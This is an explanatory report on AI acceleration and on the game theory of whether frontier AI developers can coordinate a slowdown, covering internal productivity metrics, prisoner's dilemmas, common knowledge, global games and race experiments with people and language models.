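# Ambiguous Signals, Common Knowledge and Coordinated Responses to AI Acceleration

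## What developers know about AI acceleration, and what it takes to act together

AI acceleration is the speeding up of progress in artificial intelligence caused by AI systems doing a growing share of the research behind their successors. "Developers" here means the companies and state projects that train the most capable, or "frontier", models. By September 2026 two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had reported acceleration within their own organizations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry had to slow down.

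A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier development, and a pause is a slowdown to zero. A single developer can slow down on its own, but its rivals may then pass it and the frontier moves on much as before. The main case of interest is therefore several developers slowing down together. To do that, they need evidence of danger. Each also needs some reason to think the others will act on that evidence, which is a separate problem.

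### How AI speeds up AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments (largely writing code and gathering data), running the experiments, and analyzing the results. AI can do part of any of these, and so far it has taken over the most work in coding. A model that writes good code lets a research team test more ideas in a week. Some of those ideas work and go into the next model, which writes even better code. Many copies of a model can also work in parallel and through the night, if the developer has enough computing power ("compute") to run them.

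The extreme form of this process is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and soon surpass human intelligence. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached recursive self-improvement and that reaching it was not inevitable. People at the company still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust.

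The steps that AI does not speed up also limit how fast the loop can run, a constraint computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If AI made half of a research project instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, the project would go only twice as fast. Anthropic had already run into this limit by June. Its AI model, Claude, was producing so much code that human review had become the new bottleneck.

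### What a developer can see from the inside

Outsiders see released models and their scores on public tests, but a developer sees much more, including how AI affects its own staff's work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, with good reason. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample and question framing were poor and partly because people are bad at this kind of estimate. In a 2025 METR experiment, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

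Records of completed work are more reliable. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company's research organization used 3.1 workdays of labor by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, for every workday of human labor. The number of experiments per researcher running them was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. However, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up only a minimal part of the agents' work.

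Developers also see results from models that nobody outside the company has tried. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its best model sped the program up about threefold. By April 2026 a newer one, Claude Mythos Preview, managed about 52-fold, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. To test judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would have done next. A second model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from November 2025. However, a footnote reports that at moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

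*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests other measures, such as comparing the compute used for AI-designed experiments with that used for human-designed ones, and spending on running models with spending on researchers' salaries. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in all and caution that none of them tracks automation perfectly. Several are commercially sensitive, so the researchers recommend reporting those to governments confidentially.

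In practice, a developer decides how much of this others see. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised in May 2026 to publish more about how AI tools were speeding up its work. Both companies published a fair amount over the following months, but a published average shows much less than the underlying data. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its internal tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

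### Why more output need not mean faster progress

Suppose a rival did see the eightfold rise in code. What should it conclude about the pace of research? Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, has worked through the arithmetic, using a standard formula from economics in which output depends on two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of a researcher's time that went to coding before AI, which Kwa puts at about half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. If AI helps less with the code that matters most, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines of code to do the same job, it falls to around two. Kwa's final estimate is roughly 2.5.

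That is the gain per researcher, but a developer's progress also depends on compute. Kwa uses a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which says that the overall speed-up equals the gain in labor to the power 0.55 times the gain in compute to the power 0.45. If compute is held fixed, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast. So the eightfold increase that Anthropic accurately reported may correspond to less than a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which is what people are worried about. Kwa does not find this reassuring, because both labor and compute are growing. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

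Growth in compute is a second reason AI's contribution is hard to measure. Kwa has compute tripling every year, which by the same rule would multiply effective research input by about 1.6 a year even if AI gave researchers no help. Models would keep improving, and it would be hard to tell from the results alone how much AI had contributed. OpenAI makes this point about its own record number of experiments, noting that its compute had also grown a lot over the same period. An earlier apparent acceleration is hard to explain for a similar reason. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI capabilities had begun to improve faster at about the time when developers started spending more compute on running models and relying more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Those changes came within a few months of each other, which makes it hard to credit any one of them, and one of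 Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration.

The evidence still has some value. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR later got unusual access to Anthropic and tentatively attributed about 80% of the company's current acceleration to AI assistance, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But sensible people can be alarmed to different degrees by the same internal data, so a developer who is alarmed cannot assume its rivals are too.

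### Who should decide the pace

In the first week of June 2026, the two companies gave different answers about what to do. Anthropic's came on June 4, in the same essay that disclosed the figures on code. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the company's research institute wrote that the world would be better off with the option of slowing frontier development or halting it for a while, so that society at large and research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) could keep up. They expected Anthropic to use the option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. One company could pause immediately, they argued, but that would mostly change who was in front. A credible pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. Someone would also have to decide beforehand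 what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the premise that governments should set the pace of AI through democratic processes, rather than any single lab, company or interest group. OpenAI observed that policymakers had no reliable way to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, and proposed that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop one as an urgent priority. OpenAI also warned that a lack of shared measurements could intensify competition among developers.

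The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* presented these as rival approaches. They did conflict over who decides, but they were closer than they looked on whether slowing should be possible at all. In a separate plan, public by June 8, OpenAI called for an international organization that would, among other things, let countries and companies slow frontier work together if safety research and society were falling behind.

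Neither company committed to slowing down based on what it already knew. Anthropic's offer depended on what other developers did, and OpenAI's depended on institutions that did not yet exist. Rivals also could not fully trust the statements, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay along with a lot of sincere belief.

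### Private signals, public signals and common knowledge

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each conclude from their own internal data that acceleration has become dangerous. Evidence that only one party sees is called a private signal. Suppose also that each developer would gladly slow down if the other two did, but would rather keep going than slow down alone.

Developers A, B and C are all worried and would all welcome a joint slowdown, yet they keep going because none of them knows what the others have concluded. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is worried and an independent 60% chance that C is. The chance that both are worried is then 36%. If A wants to be at least 60% sure that both will slow down before it does so itself, 36% is not enough. B and C reason the same way about their own rivals. The chance that both B and C will slow down is even lower than 36%, because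 a worried B still has to guess about A and C before it acts.

If an outside evaluator confirms the danger and writes to each developer in confidence, hardly anything changes, since each believed it already. The evaluator might then privately tell each developer that the other two received the same letter, without mentioning the other conversations. A now knows that B knows about the danger, but A can't tell whether B knows that A does. If B thinks A is unaware, B will expect A to keep going and will therefore keep going too, in which case A had better not slow down. Another round of private conversations could assure A that B knows A is aware, but A would then be unsure whether B knows that A has received this assurance.

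Suppose instead that the evaluator reads the finding aloud with all three in the room. Nobody learns anything new about AI, but A hears the finding, watches B and C hear it, and sees them watching A. The finding is now a public signal, meaning evidence that all parties see and know the others see. If everyone trusts the evaluator, the reading also does what the private conversations could not and makes the danger common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

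The philosopher David Lewis used common knowledge in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people keep to arrangements, such as driving on one side of the road, that are worth keeping to only if others do. The economist Robert Aumann defined it mathematically in "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976). If K(E) means "everyone knows E", then E is common knowledge when E, K(E), K(K(E)) and so on are all true. Aumann proved that people who reason correctly from the same starting beliefs cannot hold different estimates of a probability once those estimates are common knowledge, even if their private evidence differs. Developers who openly persist in different estimates of the danger must therefore have started from different assumptions, reasoned badly, or not fully believed what the others report.

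*Rational Ritual* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Chwe, applies the idea of common knowledge to practical cases. It argues that public ceremonies are effective largely because they let people see what other people have seen. In one of Chwe's examples, Apple introduced the Macintosh in an advertisement during the 1984 Super Bowl. The computer was incompatible with existing machines, so it was worth buying mainly if others bought it too, and every viewer knew that millions more were watching.

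Common knowledge of a danger makes a joint slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee it. If A leaves the room still expecting B and C to race, A will race, and so will they. The example also assumed that each developer would rather slow down with the others than pull ahead while they slow. If that is false, reading the finding aloud won't lead to a joint slowdown.

Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that in September 2026, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI publicly agreed with Amodei's essay within a day of its publication. Each then knew that the others said they were worried, but they still could not see most of the evidence behind one another's worry and had no assurance about what the others would do. Which signals or institutions could provide that evidence and assurance, and so make a joint slowdown possible, and when would they fail?

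## Working out whether developers face a dilemma or a coordination problem

The example of developers A, B and C assumed that each would rather slow down with the others than pull ahead while the others slowed. Which remedies can work depends on whether real developers have this preference.

### A two-developer example

Take two developers, each choosing once between racing and slowing down. Count the outcome in which both race as 0. A developer that slows avoids some danger, which is worth t to it. If its rival races on, it also falls behind, which costs it 1. A developer that races while its rival slows gains a lead worth f, and in this example f is 0.4. Each developer's payoffs are then:

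| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | t | t − 1 |
| **Race** | 0.4 | 0 |

If the rival slows, slowing is better when t is above 0.4. If the rival races, slowing is better only when t is above 1.

Suppose t is 0.2. If its rival slows, a developer earns 0.4 by racing and 0.2 by slowing. If its rival races, it earns 0 by racing and −0.8 by slowing. So both developers race and earn 0, though each would have earned 0.2 if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. The same reasoning holds for any t between 0 and 0.4.

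Now suppose t is 0.6. Slowing is better than racing if the rival slows (0.6 against 0.4) and worse if the rival races (−0.4 against 0), so each developer wants to do whatever the other does. There are two equilibria, one where both slow and one where both race, and in each, neither developer can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this kind of coordination problem a stag hunt, and it arises for every t between 0.4 and 1. At 0.6, a developer should slow if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow.

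Above 1, each developer slows whatever its rival does. Below 0, the losses from slowing outweigh the danger it avoids, so both developers prefer that they both race, and there is nothing to coordinate.

At 0.6, what the developers lack is assurance about each other. At 0.2 assurance is useless, and something has to change the payoffs. A fine of 0.3 for racing would do it, since racing against a rival that slows would then earn only 0.1. Information can also change the problem itself. If a trusted finding raises both developers' estimate of t from 0.2 to 0.6, their dilemma becomes a coordination problem, so bad news about AI can make cooperation easier. (If each has only its own noisy estimate of t, its switching threshold, the level of danger at which it goes from racing to slowing, also depends on what it thinks the other has seen.)

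The example favors slowing in one respect, because it assumes that a developer gets the full benefit of slowing even when it slows alone. Much of the danger from AI is shared, so suppose instead that each developer's slowdown removes half the danger for both of them. Slowing alone then earns t/2 − 1, and racing against a rival that slows earns t/2 + 0.4. Both boundaries double, so the dilemma now extends up to t = 0.8, and neither developer slows alone until t passes 2.

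### Would a developer race if its rival had stopped?

By July 2026 the prisoner's dilemma had become a common description of the AI industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used it in reporting a petition that asked Washington to back an international way of pacing development, signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies. As quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow unilaterally. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) agreed that no company could credibly slow alone.

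All of this could be true without there being a prisoner's dilemma. It shows that a developer loses by slowing alone and that both developers would do better slowing together than racing together, but this holds at t = 0.6 as well as at t = 0.2. The two cases differ only in what a developer would do if it knew its rival had slowed.

Several people have argued that it would race. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be extremely unstable, because a country that broke the agreement could gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence offers no precedent, because a nuclear power can retaliate with weapons it has held unused, while a country that has refrained from building advanced AI has nothing to retaliate with. A great deal of money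 is also at stake. Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%, and reported fears among American companies and policymakers that slowing alone would give China the lead in AI.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models how large the danger from accelerating must be to outweigh the gain. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for human thinking on most important tasks. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates while its rival is cautious, it lowers the rival's chance of being first from one-half to x and gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), but each country suffers expected harm c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they have a coordination problem. For example,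 if accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, the gain is 3. The harm falls on both countries as soon as either accelerates, so in this model neither would slow down if the other accelerated, however large c was.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher that quotes both Aschenbrenner and Ash, restates the problem in terms of the probability of catastrophe. If the rival has stopped, then stopping too is worth 0, while building superintelligence is a gamble between winning and doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of doom is below 10%, and if doom is 99 times as bad, only when it is below 1%. The threshold is 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, yet Ash thought a pact would require a chance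 of doom well above 50%. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect the calculation, because a rival that has stopped can't win. This is a good answer to Ash as long as the rival really has stopped, but Ash was partly worried about building in secret, and the essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

The argument that self-interest can support a full moratorium goes back at least to Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argued that if superintelligence would be as decisive as advocates of racing believe, then racing to build it is extremely dangerous for the racers, because it invites war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. They called this a trust dilemma, another name for a coordination problem. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) questioned the benefit of winning, specifically whether it would allow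 a country to dominate the losers completely.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer the most detailed version. Two states choose between racing and pausing, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe does harm C, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all contest, their formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states have a coordination problem, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. Pausing alone can be the better choice in this model because the state that pauses may still win, and do so safely. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

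An uneven race is harder to stop. If one state is 95% likely to win when both make the same choice, it will pause at almost any value of C, but by the same formulas its rival will keep racing until C reaches about 3.9. Evidence of danger that easily convinces the leader to pause may therefore not convince its rival.

C stands for what governments believe, and nobody has measured it. Roussel and colleagues take open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes as signs that C is rising, though they accept that competition still dominates. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their calculation shows that a moratorium could be in a state's interest, so the critics' claim that it never could be is too strong. Whether a moratorium is in any state's interest today depends on numbers that are still guesses.

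### When firms can watch each other and respond

Real developers can change speed at any time and react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out what two profit-maximizing firms would do in that situation without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which covers both alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm is no further along than safety. Once it is ahead of safety, disaster can strike at any time. The chance of disaster per unit of time is called the hazard, and it stays level or rises as the gap grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

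e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

where A₁ is its own capability and A₂ its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and α is larger than β, so both gain if both advance equally.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In the racing pattern, both firms go at full speed forever. In the pacing pattern, the firm behind catches up, the firm ahead at some point lets it do so, and the two then move forward together at safety's speed, g. (If safety is too far behind, the leader races forever even in the pacing pattern, because waiting would cost too much. A slowdown that is possible now may not be possible later.)

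Because the hazard can keep rising during a race, they summarize it with a single number. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would make a race starting level with safety worth exactly as much to the firms as the real one. Their Theorem 1 then divides the possibilities into three regions:

- **Racing only.** If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level with safety cannot sustain permanent pacing.
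- **Racing and pacing.** If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both patterns are equilibria.
- **Pacing only.** If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

One cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the profit growth two firms gain by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, both are better off racing. Another cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. If the hazard is larger than this, a firm in the lead gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

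In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the two cutoffs, so both patterns are possible. With a discount rate of 3, racing together is worth 1/2.9, or 0.3448, for each unit of current profit, and pacing together is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, so both firms would rather pace together.

But suppose one of them has a small lead and slows down first, letting its rival catch up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing and ends up with 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing all along. It will therefore not slow down for a rival it knows is committed to racing. If the rival joins it in pacing once they are level, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. A failed attempt thus leaves the leader about 0.005 worse off, and a successful one leaves it about 0.025 better off. Slowing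 first is worthwhile if the rival is more than about 17% likely to join in. The threshold in the one-shot example at t = 0.6 was two-thirds. It is lower here because the leader can see that its offer has failed and resume racing. These parameters are illustrative, not estimates of the AI industry, and a firm with a larger lead has more to lose by waiting.

The basic model has no counterpart to the dilemma at t = 0.2. If the firms start level with safety, they can sustain pacing whenever both would earn at least as much from it as from racing. Pulling ahead is unattractive because the rival sees it immediately and races too. This deterrent weakens if firms can hide what their newest models can do. The original prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on developers being unable to respond to each other in time.

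Two further results bear on policy. First, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that pace give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Second, in the racing-only region, both firms prefer to race, as they do when g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.4. They count only their own lost profits, not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they took some of that harm into account.

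### Doubts that coordination is hard, or worth having

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks people give up on coordination too easily. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace called it basic and obvious that not building dangerous AI deserved at least some consideration. Grace was blunter in *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run leading AI companies and all say that AI poses a huge risk. Grace asks who would stop the four of them if they talked and agreed to a mutual pause, and whether they would really be unable to work out the verification. China's leader would also have to agree, but Grace asks whether anyone has established that he is beyond reason or that the four have nothing he wants.

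Grace argues that AI may not be an arms race. In an ordinary arms race one side can get ahead and win, but Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that the winner of an AI race may be the AI. The article compares developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person is tempted to sprint because somebody else might. *AI as a Trojan horse race* adds that if you watch rival cities haul wooden horses through their gates, you can infer that they are racing but not whether they should be.

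This last point seems right, and people often miss it. Developers would race in a prisoner's dilemma, but they would also race in a coordination problem that had gone badly, or if they had misjudged their own interests, so the fact that they are racing doesn't show which it is. It is less clear that coordination is easy. The company leaders who endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown still lacked assurance about one another, and Grace's questions about verification do not provide any. A chief executive's interests may also differ from those of the company's investors. The TIME article itself observes that investors and researchers seeking fame and fortune may care about winning much more than the public does.

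Other people think that a slowdown would be a mistake even if it were easy to arrange, because the danger is too small or the benefits of AI are too large. In the two-developer example, they believe that t is below 0. Game theorists call this deadlock, and it resembles Fudenberg and Koh's racing-only region. People can hold this view without being indifferent to catastrophe. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that for an individual decision-maker, getting superintelligence soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Someone who values winning that highly might accept a considerable risk. Theory can't show that this person is wrong, since the disagreement is about how dangerous and how beneficial AI will be. Such a developer would keep racing even if promised that its rivals would slow down, which makes things worse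 for the others.

### How people and language models play AI races

Experimenters can set the incentives and see what players do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. The main analysis included 338 participants. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

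Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback, which could wipe out the winner's earnings. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. If both players always chose Safe, each could expect about 59 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 units under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap, so constant racing left both much worse off at the higher caps. But in a nine-round race under the 90% cap, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival that never did won the whole prize instead of half, with a 10% risk of losing everything.

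The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but they found no significant difference. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played either. But in the researchers' full statistical model, a player who had just played Safe in a level race had about 80% higher odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, and those who were behind took more risks.

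These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, and the researchers warn against treating them as causal. The experiment also can't show whether real developers face a dilemma or a coordination problem, because the researchers chose the payoffs. It leaves out shared danger, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Still, it suggests that people in a race pay more attention to what their rival is doing than to how bad the risk is. If executives are similar, a warning about danger that includes no information about their rivals may have little effect.

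Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and collected 60 sequences of play from each. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but it played differently. The rival's last move accounted for only 7% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of its choices, compared with 48% in a model of the human choices. When the researchers sorted all the sequences into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while almost all of the two Claude models' play fell into two.

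It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. They did not report this test for the seven models above, which may do better. The larger problem with using language models as stand-ins for developers is that the prompt easily steers them. Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way.

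## Finding the level of danger at which developers slow down on private evidence

The two-developer example treated t, the value to a developer of the danger it avoids by slowing, as a number that both developers knew. Real developers would each have their own estimate, based on evidence the other had not seen. This makes a large difference even if the estimates are good. When both developers know t exactly and it lies between 0.4 and 1, both slowing and both racing are equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which will happen. When each has a slightly noisy private estimate instead, only one pattern of behavior is an equilibrium, and in half of that range the developers race.

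Economists call this a global game. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) defines it as a game in which the payoffs are drawn at random from a class of possible games and each player observes them with some noise. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used the idea in 1998 to explain speculative attacks on currencies, which pay off only if enough speculators join in.

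### Ruling out choices from both ends

The gain from pulling ahead of a rival that slows, f, stays at 0.4, and the cost of falling behind stays at 1. Each developer now gets a private reading of t, equal to the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a reading is usually within 0.1 of the true value. Before the readings, every value of t is equally likely. A developer that reads 0.6 therefore expects t to be 0.6, and thinks its rival is equally likely to have read above or below 0.6.

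At some readings, a developer's best choice doesn't depend on what its rival does. Developer A races if its reading is below 0.4, because racing is then better even if B is certain to slow. It slows if its reading is above 1, because slowing is then better even if B is certain to race. Developer B follows the same rule, and A knows this.

Now suppose A reads 0.41. If A were certain that B would slow, slowing would be very slightly better. But there is a 44% chance that B read less than 0.4 and will race, so A can be at most 56% sure that B will slow. A would need to be 98% sure, so it races. The same calculation rules out slowing at every reading up to about 0.48.

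B can work this out too, so each developer knows that the other will race on any reading below 0.48. Both will therefore race on any reading below 0.53, which makes them race below 0.57, and so on. The same reasoning works downward from high readings. If A reads 0.99, it thinks there is a 44% chance that B read more than 1 and will slow. A 2% chance would be enough to make A slow at that reading, so it slows.

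| Round of reasoning | Race on any reading below | Slow on any reading above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Limit | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Each round closes about a quarter of the remaining distance, and the two boundaries meet at 0.7, the switching threshold. Both developers slow above it and race below it.

There is a quicker way to find it. If the rival slows with probability p, slowing beats racing by

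pt + (1 − p)(t − 1) − pf = t − 1 + p(1 − f)

A developer whose reading is exactly at the threshold thinks its rival is equally likely to be above it or below it, so p is one-half. It must also be indifferent between slowing and racing, or the threshold would be somewhere else. Setting the expression to zero gives

t* = (1 + f)/2

which is 0.7 when f is 0.4. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, go through the case where f is 0, which they take from Carlsson and van Damme, and get a threshold of one-half.

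The size of the errors doesn't appear in the formula. If the standard deviation were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the reasoning would take more rounds but reach the same threshold. The assumption that every t is equally likely beforehand isn't essential either, because Morris and Shin prove that with other starting beliefs the threshold approaches the same value as the errors shrink.

Chief executives won't reason through a dozen rounds of this, and Morris and Shin point out that they don't have to. A player can estimate the danger, assume the rival is equally likely to slow down or keep going, and pick the better option. Morris and Shin call this belief about the rival "Laplacian", after Pierre-Simon Laplace's suggestion that we should give unknown events equal probabilities. In this game, the simpler method leads to the same choice as the full argument at every reading.

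### Slowdowns that both developers want and neither starts

Suppose the true value of t is 0.6 and the errors are tiny. Both developers read about 0.6, both race, and both earn 0. If both had slowed, each would have earned 0.6, and neither would have wanted to back out, since racing against a rival that slows earns only 0.4. Throughout the range from 0.4 to 0.7, a joint slowdown would be good for both developers and stable once agreed, but they never reach it on private evidence alone, however accurate that evidence is.

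Such good evidence isn't enough because a developer also has to consider what its rival may have read. With errors of 0.05, a developer that reads 0.6 is practically certain that t is above 0.4 and 99.8% sure that its rival's reading is too. But the rival may well have read 0.53. A developer that reads 0.53 has to consider that its rival may have read 0.46, and a developer that reads 0.46 has to consider that its rival may have read less than 0.4, in which case the rival is certain to race. The developers who received confidential letters in the earlier example had the same problem, because each assurance still left doubt at the next level.

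An announcement that made t = 0.6 common knowledge would break this chain and make slowing together an equilibrium, but racing together would remain one. To slow down, each developer would still need to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would do the same, and the announcement alone gives it no particular reason to be that confident.

Morris and Shin, drawing on work by Sandeep Baliga and Morris, consider whether players could simply tell each other what their private evidence shows. Honest exchange can work if a player that stays out gains nothing when the other goes in. If it does gain, it will want to encourage the other to go in whatever its own evidence says, and the other will discount what it hears. AI developers face this second situation, because a developer that intends to race is better off by 0.4 if its rival slows, so it would like its rival to think the danger is high.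 Rivals therefore have reason to be wary of one another's warnings, including sincere ones.

### What moves the threshold

If c is the loss from falling behind, which has been 1 so far, the threshold is (c + f)/2. With c at 1, cutting f from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6, and raising f to 0.8 raises it to 0.9. With f at 0.4, cutting c from 1 to 0.8 also lowers the threshold to 0.6.

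Lowering c and lowering f are equally good at getting developers to slow earlier, but they have opposite effects on the band of missed slowdowns. A joint slowdown is stable once t is above f, so the band is (c − f)/2 wide. Cutting c to 0.8 narrows it from 0.3 to 0.2. Cutting f to 0.2 widens it to 0.4, because a joint slowdown becomes stable between 0.2 and 0.4 but private evidence doesn't produce one there. Protecting a developer that slows alone is the more direct remedy if the problem is coordination, but f has to come down if the problem is the temptation to pull ahead.

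When the danger is shared, so that each developer's slowdown removes half the danger for both, the threshold doubles to 1.4. The other boundaries also double.

Morris and Shin show that if the payoff from the risky action rises steadily with the share of others who take it, the threshold is the same for any number of players. But if a slowdown is worthless to those who join unless everyone does, the threshold rises with the number of developers. A developer at the threshold considers its own reading equally likely to hold any rank among the n developers' readings, so the chance that all the others read higher is 1/n. The threshold becomes 1 − (1 − f)/n, which is 0.7 for two developers, 0.8 for three and 0.88 for five. A plan that can tolerate a holdout should therefore take effect at a lower level of danger than one that needs everyone.

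### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

The argument requires slowing to become more attractive as the rival becomes more likely to slow. Because the formula multiplies p by 1 − f, this holds only when f is below 1, meaning that a developer gains less by pulling ahead than it loses by falling behind. Suppose instead that f is 1.5 and t is 1.2. If the rival slows, racing earns 1.5 and slowing earns 1.2. If the rival races, racing earns 0 and slowing earns 0.2. Each developer then wants to do the opposite of the other, as in the game of chicken. Doubt that the rival will slow now makes slowing more attractive, so the elimination stalls. Morris and Shin note that when the argument's requirement fails at the threshold, no common threshold exists for some patterns of error.

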